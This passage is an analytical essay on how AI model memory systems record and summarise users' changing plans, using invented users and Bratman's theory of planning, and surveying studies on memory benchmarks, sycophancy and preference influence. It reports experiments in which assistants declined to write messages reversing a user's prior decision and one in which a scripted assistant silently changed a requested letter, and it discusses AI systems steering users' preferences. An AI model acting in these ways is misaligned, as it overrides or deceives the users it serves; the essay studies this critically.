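2. It stores the remark in some form. It might keep the whole transcript, write a note such as "Taking nursing exams in June", or work the fact into a summary of everything it has about her.
3. It may attach a date. Without one, a note that the exams are "in five months" soon becomes misleading.
4. In March, it selects the stored text that seems relevant to her new request.
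5. It adds this text to the request, and the model answers on the basis of both.

Systems differ most in the first two steps. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, when ChatGPT's memory was introduced in April 2024, it wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. It could easily have missed a passing remark about exams. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process called "dreaming" that goes through many past conversations and works out what to remember from them.

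For the fourth step, a system can supply the same summary every time, search the old conversations, or do both. Claude's search uses retrieval-augmented generation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In this method, the system finds stored passages relevant to the request and passes them to the model. If the search misses the January transcript, the model will answer as though Ines had never mentioned her exams, even though the transcript is still stored.

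### One postponed exam

In April, Ines tells the assistant that her father is ill and that she is putting off her exams until the autumn. This conflicts with the note from January, and the system could deal with the conflict in several ways.

| What the system does | What its notes contain in May |
| --- | --- |
| Replaces the old note | "Taking nursing exams in the autumn" |
| Adds an undated note | "Taking nursing exams in June" and "Taking nursing exams in the autumn" |
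| Adds a dated note | "12 January: taking nursing exams in June" and "3 April: has put off nursing exams until the autumn because her father is ill" |

The first record is an accurate time-slice, and it is all the assistant needs to draw up a revision timetable. But suppose Carla planned in January to take the same exams in June, switched to carpentry in February, and in April returned to nursing with exams in the autumn. If the system replaces her notes too, it will have the same sentence about her in May. The assistant also can't tell from a single sentence whether Ines changed her plan or corrected a month the system had recorded wrongly.

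The second record keeps more information but is harder to use, since the assistant can't tell which note is current. ChatGPT's older list of saved memories had this problem. The technology site Thurrott quotes a description of how an entry such as "I'm training for a marathon" could become outdated and contradict another entry.

Only the third record preserves the sequence. Its dates show when Ines told the assistant about her plans, though she may have made up her mind weeks earlier. The dates also don't explain why her plans changed. We can tell that she postponed her exams for a reason because the April note includes it, but a system that recorded only dates and plans would have left it out.

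Replacing old text doesn't always erase the past, however. A system could rewrite its summary to say that Ines has been training since January and postponed her exams in April when her father fell ill. If true, this summary would serve nearly as well as the dated notes. But it could also be false, as Carla's memory of a steady year is, and someone would have to go back to the conversations to check it.

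### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle a change

In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a summary that the background process keeps up to date. One aim was to account for the passage of time. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned from Singapore to California asks where to get a takeaway. If its memory is out of date, ChatGPT recommends restaurants that are open at five in the morning in Singapore. The new system is supposed to prevent this by updating the memory that she is going to Singapore in July to say that she went there in July 2026.

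This is better than a simple replacement, since the new memory is dated and refers to the past, but it also turns a plan into something the user did. OpenAI does not explain how the system determines whether the trip took place. If it relied on the calendar alone, a user who cancelled in June without telling ChatGPT would end up with a record of a trip she never took. That might not matter for restaurant recommendations, but presenting an abandoned plan as a completed one would be a serious error in a record of her plans.

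The summary also favours whatever is useful now. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, what ChatGPT derives from past chats can change as it updates "what is most useful to remember". Carla's month of carpentry is of little use to an assistant helping her revise anatomy, so the summary could easily omit it, which would make her year look like Ines's.

Under Anthropic's older memory system, which remains available on Enterprise plans, Claude summarizes a user's conversations and updates the summary every 24 hours. The current system saves separate topics during a conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the change is available in her next conversation. Anthropic does not say whether the topic also keeps the old deadline, or whether topics are dated.

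Claude can also use information from outside its chats with the user. Anthropic explains in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that chat now shares a memory with Claude Cowork, a product for handing Claude longer tasks. So if Ines has Cowork fill in her application for a hospital placement, the record may show that she acted on her plan, not only that she said she had one.

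By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as a user's health, religion or politics, though she can choose to include them. Her reasons for changing a plan often involve these topics, so the default, though a sensible protection of privacy, removes some of the information that distinguishes a reasoned change from an arbitrary one. When a doctor tells Leila that practising the piano is damaging her hands, Claude might save the fact that she has withdrawn from the competition but not the medical advice. Her decision would then look the same as losing interest after a dull week.

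Google's Gemini can draw on the user's saved instructions, past chats, and connected services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini determines for each request whether any of this could help with the answer. The connected services can supply evidence that the user never mentioned in a chat, such as an email confirming that she has enrolled on a course. They also include Calendar, which contains dated plans.

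Evidence of what someone did can mislead us about why she did it. Google warns in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that he loves golf when he doesn't. It adds that Gemini may struggle with timing and with changes in relationships, such as divorces. Such changes often lead people to revise several plans at once.

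All three products can keep short notes or a summary alongside the original conversations. The notes mostly describe the user's present situation, while the conversations may still contain the whole sequence. Claude users on paid plans can ask what they discussed about a subject, and a search for "nursing exams" could find both what Ines said in January and what she said in April. But the model won't necessarily receive both when she asks for something else. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. A request for a revision timetable would probably not prompt a search for when Ines first chose her exam date. If she asked whether she had been unreliable this year, the earlier conversations would matter a great deal.

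### What users can see, correct and delete

Users can change these records, so an assistant's record of a person's year also depends on what she has removed. The following controls vary by plan and region. The description of Gemini's controls is based partly on Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

| | What users can see | How they can correct it | What happens when they delete something |
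| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details, and often some of the sources behind a reply | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or point out the mistake in a chat | Deleting a chat can leave behind a saved memory drawn from it, and deleting a saved memory leaves the chat |
| Claude | Every topic in memory, and links to past chats that a reply refers to | Edit a topic, or ask for the change in a chat | Deleting a chat leaves the topics drawn from it, which users can delete separately |
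| Gemini | Saved information and past chats, and usually a label when a reply uses saved information | Edit the saved information | To remove a fact that also appears in a connected app, users must delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app |

Google also has a help page on viewing and managing Gemini's memory summary. Users can ask Gemini whether it used their past chats. In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that this feature was reaching free users outside Europe. The answers and labels aren't always reliable. Google says Gemini may sometimes show the label for saved information by mistake, and OpenAI says the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

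Notes are stored separately from conversations, so a note can remain after the conversation that explains it is deleted. Ines might delete the April conversation because she finds it painful to read about her father's illness. Claude would keep the topic about her exams, and ChatGPT would keep any saved memory about them. If those entries mention only the new date, the assistant no longer has any record of why she postponed. Claude's older system, by contrast, removed deleted conversations from its summary.

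ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces future references to a subject without deleting the original conversation. A user could choose it for a plan she has given up and is tired of hearing about, and the conversation would still show that she once had the plan.

For some users, ChatGPT's saved memories have a version history. This could preserve the sequence that is lost when a new entry replaces an old one, because an entry about June might be kept as an earlier version of the entry about the autumn. But OpenAI describes version history as a control for users and does not say that the model uses it when answering.

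Claude's incognito chats add nothing to memory, and neither do ChatGPT's temporary chats unless the user later saves them. Suppose Ines discusses her doubts about nursing only in such chats and uses ordinary ones for coursework. Her record would then show steady commitment to nursing, however often she had come close to leaving.

### What tests of memory measure

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries useful information forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. In one of its examples, a user who has previously discussed her camera asks what she needs to buy for underwater flash photography, and a good answer recommends equipment that fits that camera. In another, a user who has said he is vegetarian asks for meals to prepare, and a good answer suggests only meals without meat. To test recall, OpenAI gives the model a prompt that requires a fact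 about the user and rewards a reply that uses the fact correctly.

OpenAI compared its 2026 memory system with the saved memories of 2024 and the 2025 combination of saved memories and background processing. It reports that the new system recalls facts better and shows a "substantial lift" on prompts where the passage of time affects the right answer. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and they are better evidence that memory has improved than of how often it still fails.

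An assistant could do well on all three objectives for Ines's exams with the single note "Taking nursing exams in the autumn", which is relevant and up to date. None of the objectives requires the assistant to know that she once had a different plan.

Some public benchmarks also test how well assistants register change. LongMemEval includes questions about facts that have changed and about when things happened. PersonaMem uses simulated users whose preferences change over time, and some of its questions concern the reasons for a change. An assistant that could answer such questions about Ines would know which exam date was current, which came first and what reason she gave for moving the exam.

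That is most of what one needs to follow a single change of plan. But on Bratman's model, self-governance over time also depends on how plans are connected, and someone could remember every plan correctly without knowing which plans served which others. Suppose an assistant has stored that Ines takes a chemistry course, keeps Tuesdays free, turned down a job and swims on Thursdays. We could test whether it understands how these are connected by asking which of them she would have reason to rethink if she gave up nursing. The chemistry course was a means to nursing, and so were the free Tuesdays if she keeps them for lectures. She turned down the job because its shifts clashed with her lectures, so she might now ask whether it is still open. The swimming has nothing to do with nursing, but if she took it up in the same week as the chemistry, an assistant that guessed from dates would wrongly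 connect them.

A second test could check whether the assistant can tell that Ines reconsidered a plan for a reason. It would use three versions of her history, in each of which she postpones her exams on 3 April:

- In the first, her father falls ill in March, and she says that this is why she is postponing.
- In the second, he falls ill in May, and she has given no reason for postponing in April.
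- In the third, he falls ill in March, but she never connects his illness with the exams.

In the first version, the right answer is that she postponed because of her father's illness. In the second, his illness can't be the reason, because it came later. In the third, it may well be the reason, but her conversations don't show whether it was, and the assistant should say so. All three versions have the same exam dates and final plan, so an assistant could answer every question about those correctly and still fail this test.

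A capable language model would probably do well on both tests if it received all of Ines's conversations in order. A more useful experiment would give the model only what a memory system had kept after a year of summaries, replacements and deletions. If it failed, we could give it the full transcripts to see whether the cause was the model's reasoning or information the memory system had lost.

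## What a conversation record can show about a user's plans

Even an assistant with a complete, ordered record of its conversations with a user would have only what she chose to type. An invented example can help show how far that record would help us apply Bratman's model.

### Twelve conversations about a course

Greta wants to take a $3,000 evening course in bookbinding. In January she plans to save $500 a month for it, and over six months her plans come up in twelve conversations with her assistant.

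| Date | What Greta writes |
| --- | --- |
| 6 January | She will save $500 a month until the end of June, and she wants help with a budget |
| 20 January | She has arranged a bank transfer for every payday and will cook at home on weekdays |
| 3 February | She has saved January's $500 and turned down a skiing trip because of the course |
| 17 February | Her rent is going up by $150 a month, so she will save $350 from her salary and earn the other $150 by babysitting |
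| 5 March | Two colleges offer the course and she can't rank them, but she has settled on Northgate |
| 21 March | A weekend away with friends is worth more to her than this month's saving, so she wants a hotel |
| 24 March | She got carried away and wishes she had kept the money for the course |
| 4 April | She is going to Southbank instead, though nothing has changed |
| 15 April | She is going to Northgate after all, for no particular reason |
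| 9 May | She has tried a one-day class and talked to two bookbinders, and she is no longer sure about the course |
| 23 May | She liked the idea of bookbinding more than the work. She will use her savings to move nearer her sister, who has just had a baby |
| 20 June | She wants to compare removal firms, and she is glad she dropped the course |

### Evidence for each part of the model

On Bratman's model, someone who governs herself over time is engaged in a planned activity. Greta's message of 6 January is direct evidence of one, and we know which period matters because she says when she will finish. But people often describe plans that merely appeal to them, so her next two messages are better evidence that she had settled on hers. On 20 January she works out how to get the money, and on 3 February she turns down a trip that would have used it up.

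The model also requires connections between her plans at different times. When Greta writes about "the other $150" in February, she is filling in the plan she made in January rather than starting a new one. Bratman thinks such references are often implicit, so we can't infer much when someone doesn't mention an earlier plan. If Greta asks for cheap weekday recipes, she may be carrying out her plan without saying so.

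It is harder to tell whether she governs herself at each of these times. Her messages give her reasons, but they don't show that those reasons moved her, or that nobody was pressuring her as she typed. She may also never mention her concern to govern herself over time. Bratman infers this concern as the best explanation of how willpower can be self-governed, and he allows that it may be implicit. Even if Greta wrote that for once she wanted to finish something, she might mean only that she dislikes leaving things unfinished.

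Dates are most useful for tracking Greta's later attitudes. They let us distinguish what she thought of the weekend on 21 March from what she thought of it on 24 March. By June, she might confuse the two when relying on memory.

### Four changes of plan

On 17 February Greta revises a sub-plan. She still means to save $500 a month for the same course, but the rent gives her a new reason to find the money another way. This reading would be wrong if she never did any babysitting, because she would then have cut her saving to $350 a month and would be $750 short at the end of June.

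The weekend away is a lapse, but nobody could tell that from her message of 21 March. She compares two things she values and picks one, as she would if she had thought it over carefully. The evidence comes three days later, when she returns to her earlier view, much as Nora does after the party. Regret about something she couldn't have known, such as a weekend of rain, wouldn't be evidence of a lapse. Her regret may also fade. Her plan was due to run until the end of June, and by then, with the course finished, she may be glad she went.

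On this reading, Greta shuffles between colleges in April. She could have stayed with Northgate without acting against anything she cared about, though the break in her plans is small because she still plans to take the course. But there may be no break, because she may never have settled on Northgate. People use assistants to think aloud, and telling one that she has settled may be Greta's way of finding out how the choice feels. A deposit would be better evidence. The reading would also fail if a tutor from Southbank had rung her on 3 April and she hadn't thought the call worth mentioning.

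By 23 May, Greta seems to have thought carefully and changed her goal. She took two weeks to decide, her reason fits what she learned from the class, and she still endorses the decision a month later. However, someone making excuses could write the same messages. If she had already spent her savings, or if a friend's mockery had put her off, what she said about the bookbinders would be a cover story. We would also have to reconsider if she told the assistant next spring that she had lost her nerve.

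### What never reaches the record

The record begins after Greta became interested in bookbinding, so it can't show where the interest came from, just as a record of Victor's year couldn't. She could tell the assistant how it began, but she would be reporting a memory, which may be false. A historical theorist therefore can't judge her autonomy from these conversations alone.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose she had written nothing between February and May. Her bank could have kept making the transfers every payday, and she would have little to ask about if the plan was running smoothly. A user may well have more to say about a plan in trouble. We would need her bank statements to find out whether she had abandoned the plan.

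She may also do much of her planning elsewhere. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people install a browser extension that tracked their use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for two weeks. Some of their conversations took place in phone apps, which the extension did not cover. One participant chose hotels and restaurants by moving between ChatGPT, Google Maps and an app for hotel points. An assistant with only her ChatGPT conversations could miss the reason for her final choice.

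Memory systems then lose or distort some of what users do type. The robot assistant in *CarryOn* (2026) has instructions not to store one-off wishes, such as not wanting meat today. This rule is sensible in a kitchen, but a lapse is often a one-off departure from a lasting plan. If Greta's assistant followed the same rule, it might store her plan to save but not her weekend away.

A system can also add things that never happened. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, tests for fabricated, mistaken, conflicting and missing memories, which arise when a system extracts or updates information from conversations. An assistant may also fill in missing details with assumptions, as *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) explains. For instance, it might write in a summary that Greta switched colleges because of the fees, only because people usually have some such reason,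 and this would make her shuffle look like a reasoned revision.

Users can introduce errors of this kind too. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model will confirm a false memory that is not in its store. If Greta claimed in June that she had been thinking of moving since January, an agreeable assistant might confirm it, and a later summary might record it as fact.

### How often a flag would be wrong

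Suppose 20% of departures from plans are lapses and the rest are genuine changes of mind. A developer builds a classifier that flags lapses so the assistant can respond to them. It catches 90% of the lapses and wrongly flags 15% of the genuine changes.

Out of 100 departures from a plan, 20 are lapses and 80 are genuine changes of mind. The classifier flags 18 of the lapses and 12 of the changes of mind. So 60% of its 30 flags are correct, and the other 40% are for users who really changed their minds.

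The result depends heavily on how common lapses are. If only 10% of departures were lapses, about 40% of the same classifier's flags would be right. With lapses at 20%, nine out of ten flags would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 2.5% of genuine changes, instead of 15%. Genuine changes may not be rare. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's higher-level goals can change significantly over months, and that most metrics for language models do not allow for this.

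The two kinds of error also do different harm. If the classifier misses Greta's weekend, she loses a month's saving, which she can make up. If it flags her decision of 23 May, the assistant treats a considered decision as a moment of weakness. She can say she has thought it through, but people under temptation often say that too, so the assistant may not believe her.

To measure these error rates, a developer would need to know which departures really were lapses, and the best evidence is often what users think later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension collected later opinions, though about the chatbots' answers and not the participants' own decisions. It prompted participants for a rating after a conversation and again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation. Only 71 of 182 conversations received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in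 40 of these cases, and 32 of those changes were decreases. With eight participants, this is weak evidence about how often people revise such judgements, but it is a reason not to rely on the first one.

### Reminding, asking and staying silent

On 21 March the assistant could find Greta a hotel and mention that she had planned to put this month's $500 towards the course. If she had lost sight of the plan, that reminder might be all she needed. On 23 May it would be pointless, because she is already writing about the plan, and if the assistant repeated it she could reasonably take it as pressure.

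The case for reminding Greta is stronger if she has asked for reminders. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. This is similar to Ulysses's arrangement with his crew. Greta could ask for something milder, such as a reminder whenever she is about to spend more than $200. She would still be free to ignore it.

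If the assistant asks her, it doesn't have to decide whether she is lapsing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that assistants periodically ask users whether they still want to prioritise their stored goals. It also suggests organising stored memories around projects such as a move or a change of career. The closest evidence on the effects of asking comes from an experiment by Yang.

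In that experiment, 360 people worked through an investment scenario with an assistant whose replies Yang had written in advance. With its help, they first wrote a letter urging others to back a startup. Later in the scenario, they decided to withdraw and asked it for a letter cancelling their investment. When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88.3% sent it. When it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go ahead, 60.7% sent one.

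So even a polite question can stop people from doing what they had decided to do. But participants in the second group had to answer the question before they received a draft, and this extra step may explain part of the drop. An assistant could instead write Greta's email to the college and put its question underneath.

The experiment also suggests why asking a question might be worthwhile. Even when the assistant complied at once, 43.3% of participants ended up saying they wanted to suspend the investment, not cancel it. Many of them had evidently not made up their minds, although they had signed a statement explaining their withdrawal. Among participants who were offered the assistant's view, 67.6% of those who chose to hear it switched to suspending, compared with 41.7% of those who went ahead without it. The difference may reflect how unsure they already were, since they chose whether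 to listen.

The worst response was to change the letter without telling participants. In one group, the assistant produced a letter that suspended the investment, and 75% of participants sent it. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than people who had received the letter they asked for did. This would be like Greta asking for an email to give up her place and getting one that defers it until the autumn.

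Yang also tested six language models without a script. Each model first spent ten rounds discussing a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who then asked for an email or announcement that contradicted the position they had reached. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 and usually asked for an explanation or asked the user to reconsider. Without the earlier discussion, the five models Yang could test wrote all 130 requested messages. The simulated executive gave no reason for the reversal, unlike Greta on 23 May, and each run was one long conversation. We therefore don't know whether stored memories would have the same effect, or whether a good reason would remove it.

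While Greta is switching between colleges, the assistant could reasonably say nothing until she has to pay a deposit, because little depends on the choice before then and frequent questions about small changes would be tiresome. But silence about a plan is not always neutral. If the assistant answers her request of 21 March with an enthusiastic list of spa hotels, it encourages her to depart from her plan without mentioning it.

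### An assistant that shapes the plans it records

Suppose the plan had not been Greta's idea. On 6 January she only asked how people pay for evening courses, and the assistant suggested saving $500 a month. It then congratulated her on the first transfer and reminded her before every payday. In February its record would show a user keeping steadily to her plan, but its own messages would have helped her do so. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes personalisation as a feedback loop of this kind, in which each interaction updates the system's model of the user and that model guides the system's next action.

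Greta may still be governing herself, just as she could be if a note in her diary helped her keep to the plan. On Bratman's model, this depends on whether she saves because she still intends to take the course, with the reminder only bringing it to mind. If she saves to stop the reminders, the assistant is cajoling her, and she is managing her spending more than governing it. The dates and amounts could be the same in both cases.

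*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence precisely. It uses a variable, θ, to represent a person's changing state of mind, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system influences her if it changes the probabilities of the different paths θ could take over time, compared with what they would have been had the system done nothing. By this definition, the assistant influences Greta if its reminders make her more likely to keep wanting the course.

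Carroll and colleagues then ask whose evaluations a system should try to satisfy when a person's preferences change. They compare eight answers, three of which are easy to apply to Greta:

- If the assistant serves her January preferences throughout, it will keep steering her towards bookbinding after she has good reason to stop.
- If it serves whatever she prefers at each moment, it can do better by changing her preferences. In an example with a user called Bob, he rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total will convert him.
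- If it serves the preferences she ends up with, it has an incentive to leave her satisfied by any means available.

The danger with the last answer also applies when we use regret as evidence. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise Greta's eventual satisfaction, it might have talked her out of any regret about the course, and her message of 20 June would be weak evidence of whether she decided well in May.

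Carroll and colleagues argue that all eight answers have serious flaws, because each either risks influence that the person would not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. None of the answers takes account of how a person's evaluations are connected. If Greta had drifted away from bookbinding for no reason, but her evaluations before and after had been the same as they actually were, every objective would score the assistant's actions the same way. A planning theorist would want to distinguish that case from the actual one.

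*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline policy. One limit applies to each step and another to the total. The limit on the total matters because a limit on each step alone could allow each of the surgeon's weekly changes to Mary. But the baseline is hard to identify for Greta, because without an assistant she might have saved in some other way or never made a plan.

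### How much influence studies have found

Several studies have found that memory makes models more inclined to agree with users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people. They then had models answer questions about personal conflicts, with and without a profile drawn from one participant's conversations, and used another model to judge whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. With the profiles, answers that found no fault increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change.

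How a system stores memories also seems to matter. Across three memory systems and five models, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy when models used extracted memories than when they received the chat history, and traced much of the increase to the extraction. But memory isn't the only cause. In a control test for *PersistBench* (2026), five models still failed about 30% of the time with memories switched off. The judging model could see the memories, though, and may have counted some chance agreement as failure.

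This tendency is the opposite of the one Yang studied. Given the same stored plan, an assistant that gives too much weight to Greta's history may resist her decision of 23 May, while one that is too eager to agree may tell her on 21 March that she deserves a break.

Evidence that memory changes what users do is weaker. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots that used summaries of earlier sessions, answers to a survey, or no personal information. They analysed data from 992 participants, who had discussed relationships with the chatbot on five consecutive days. Memory made no significant difference to how close participants felt to the chatbot, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a later task. With memory, they accepted slightly more of its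 plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and the effect small (0.17 standard deviations). Participants became more willing to take advice over the five days whether or not the chatbot remembered them. For someone like Greta, who uses an assistant for months, repeated use may therefore matter more than memory, though five days is a short test.

A single conversation can affect what people say they value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), up to ten minutes with a language model shifted participants' reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with non-interactive AI content. The effect had faded by the next task. If Greta announces a new goal at the end of a long discussion with her assistant, it would be wise to wait a few days before replacing the old one.

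A user's approval of a conversation is not a reliable guide either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might be forming distorted beliefs, making inauthentic value judgements or acting against their own values. Users rated conversations more highly when this risk was greater. Asking people for their opinion can also change it. One of Gebreegziabher and colleagues' participants became more critical of flattering answers because the repeated surveys made her notice them.

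A developer could test how much of a user's steadiness comes from reminders. With users' consent, the assistant would send reminders before some paydays, chosen at random, but not others. If Greta saved as reliably without a reminder as with one, her steadiness would more likely come from her own plan than from the reminders. It would also help to record with each stored plan whether she or the assistant first proposed it, and whether a reminder came just before she said she was keeping to it.
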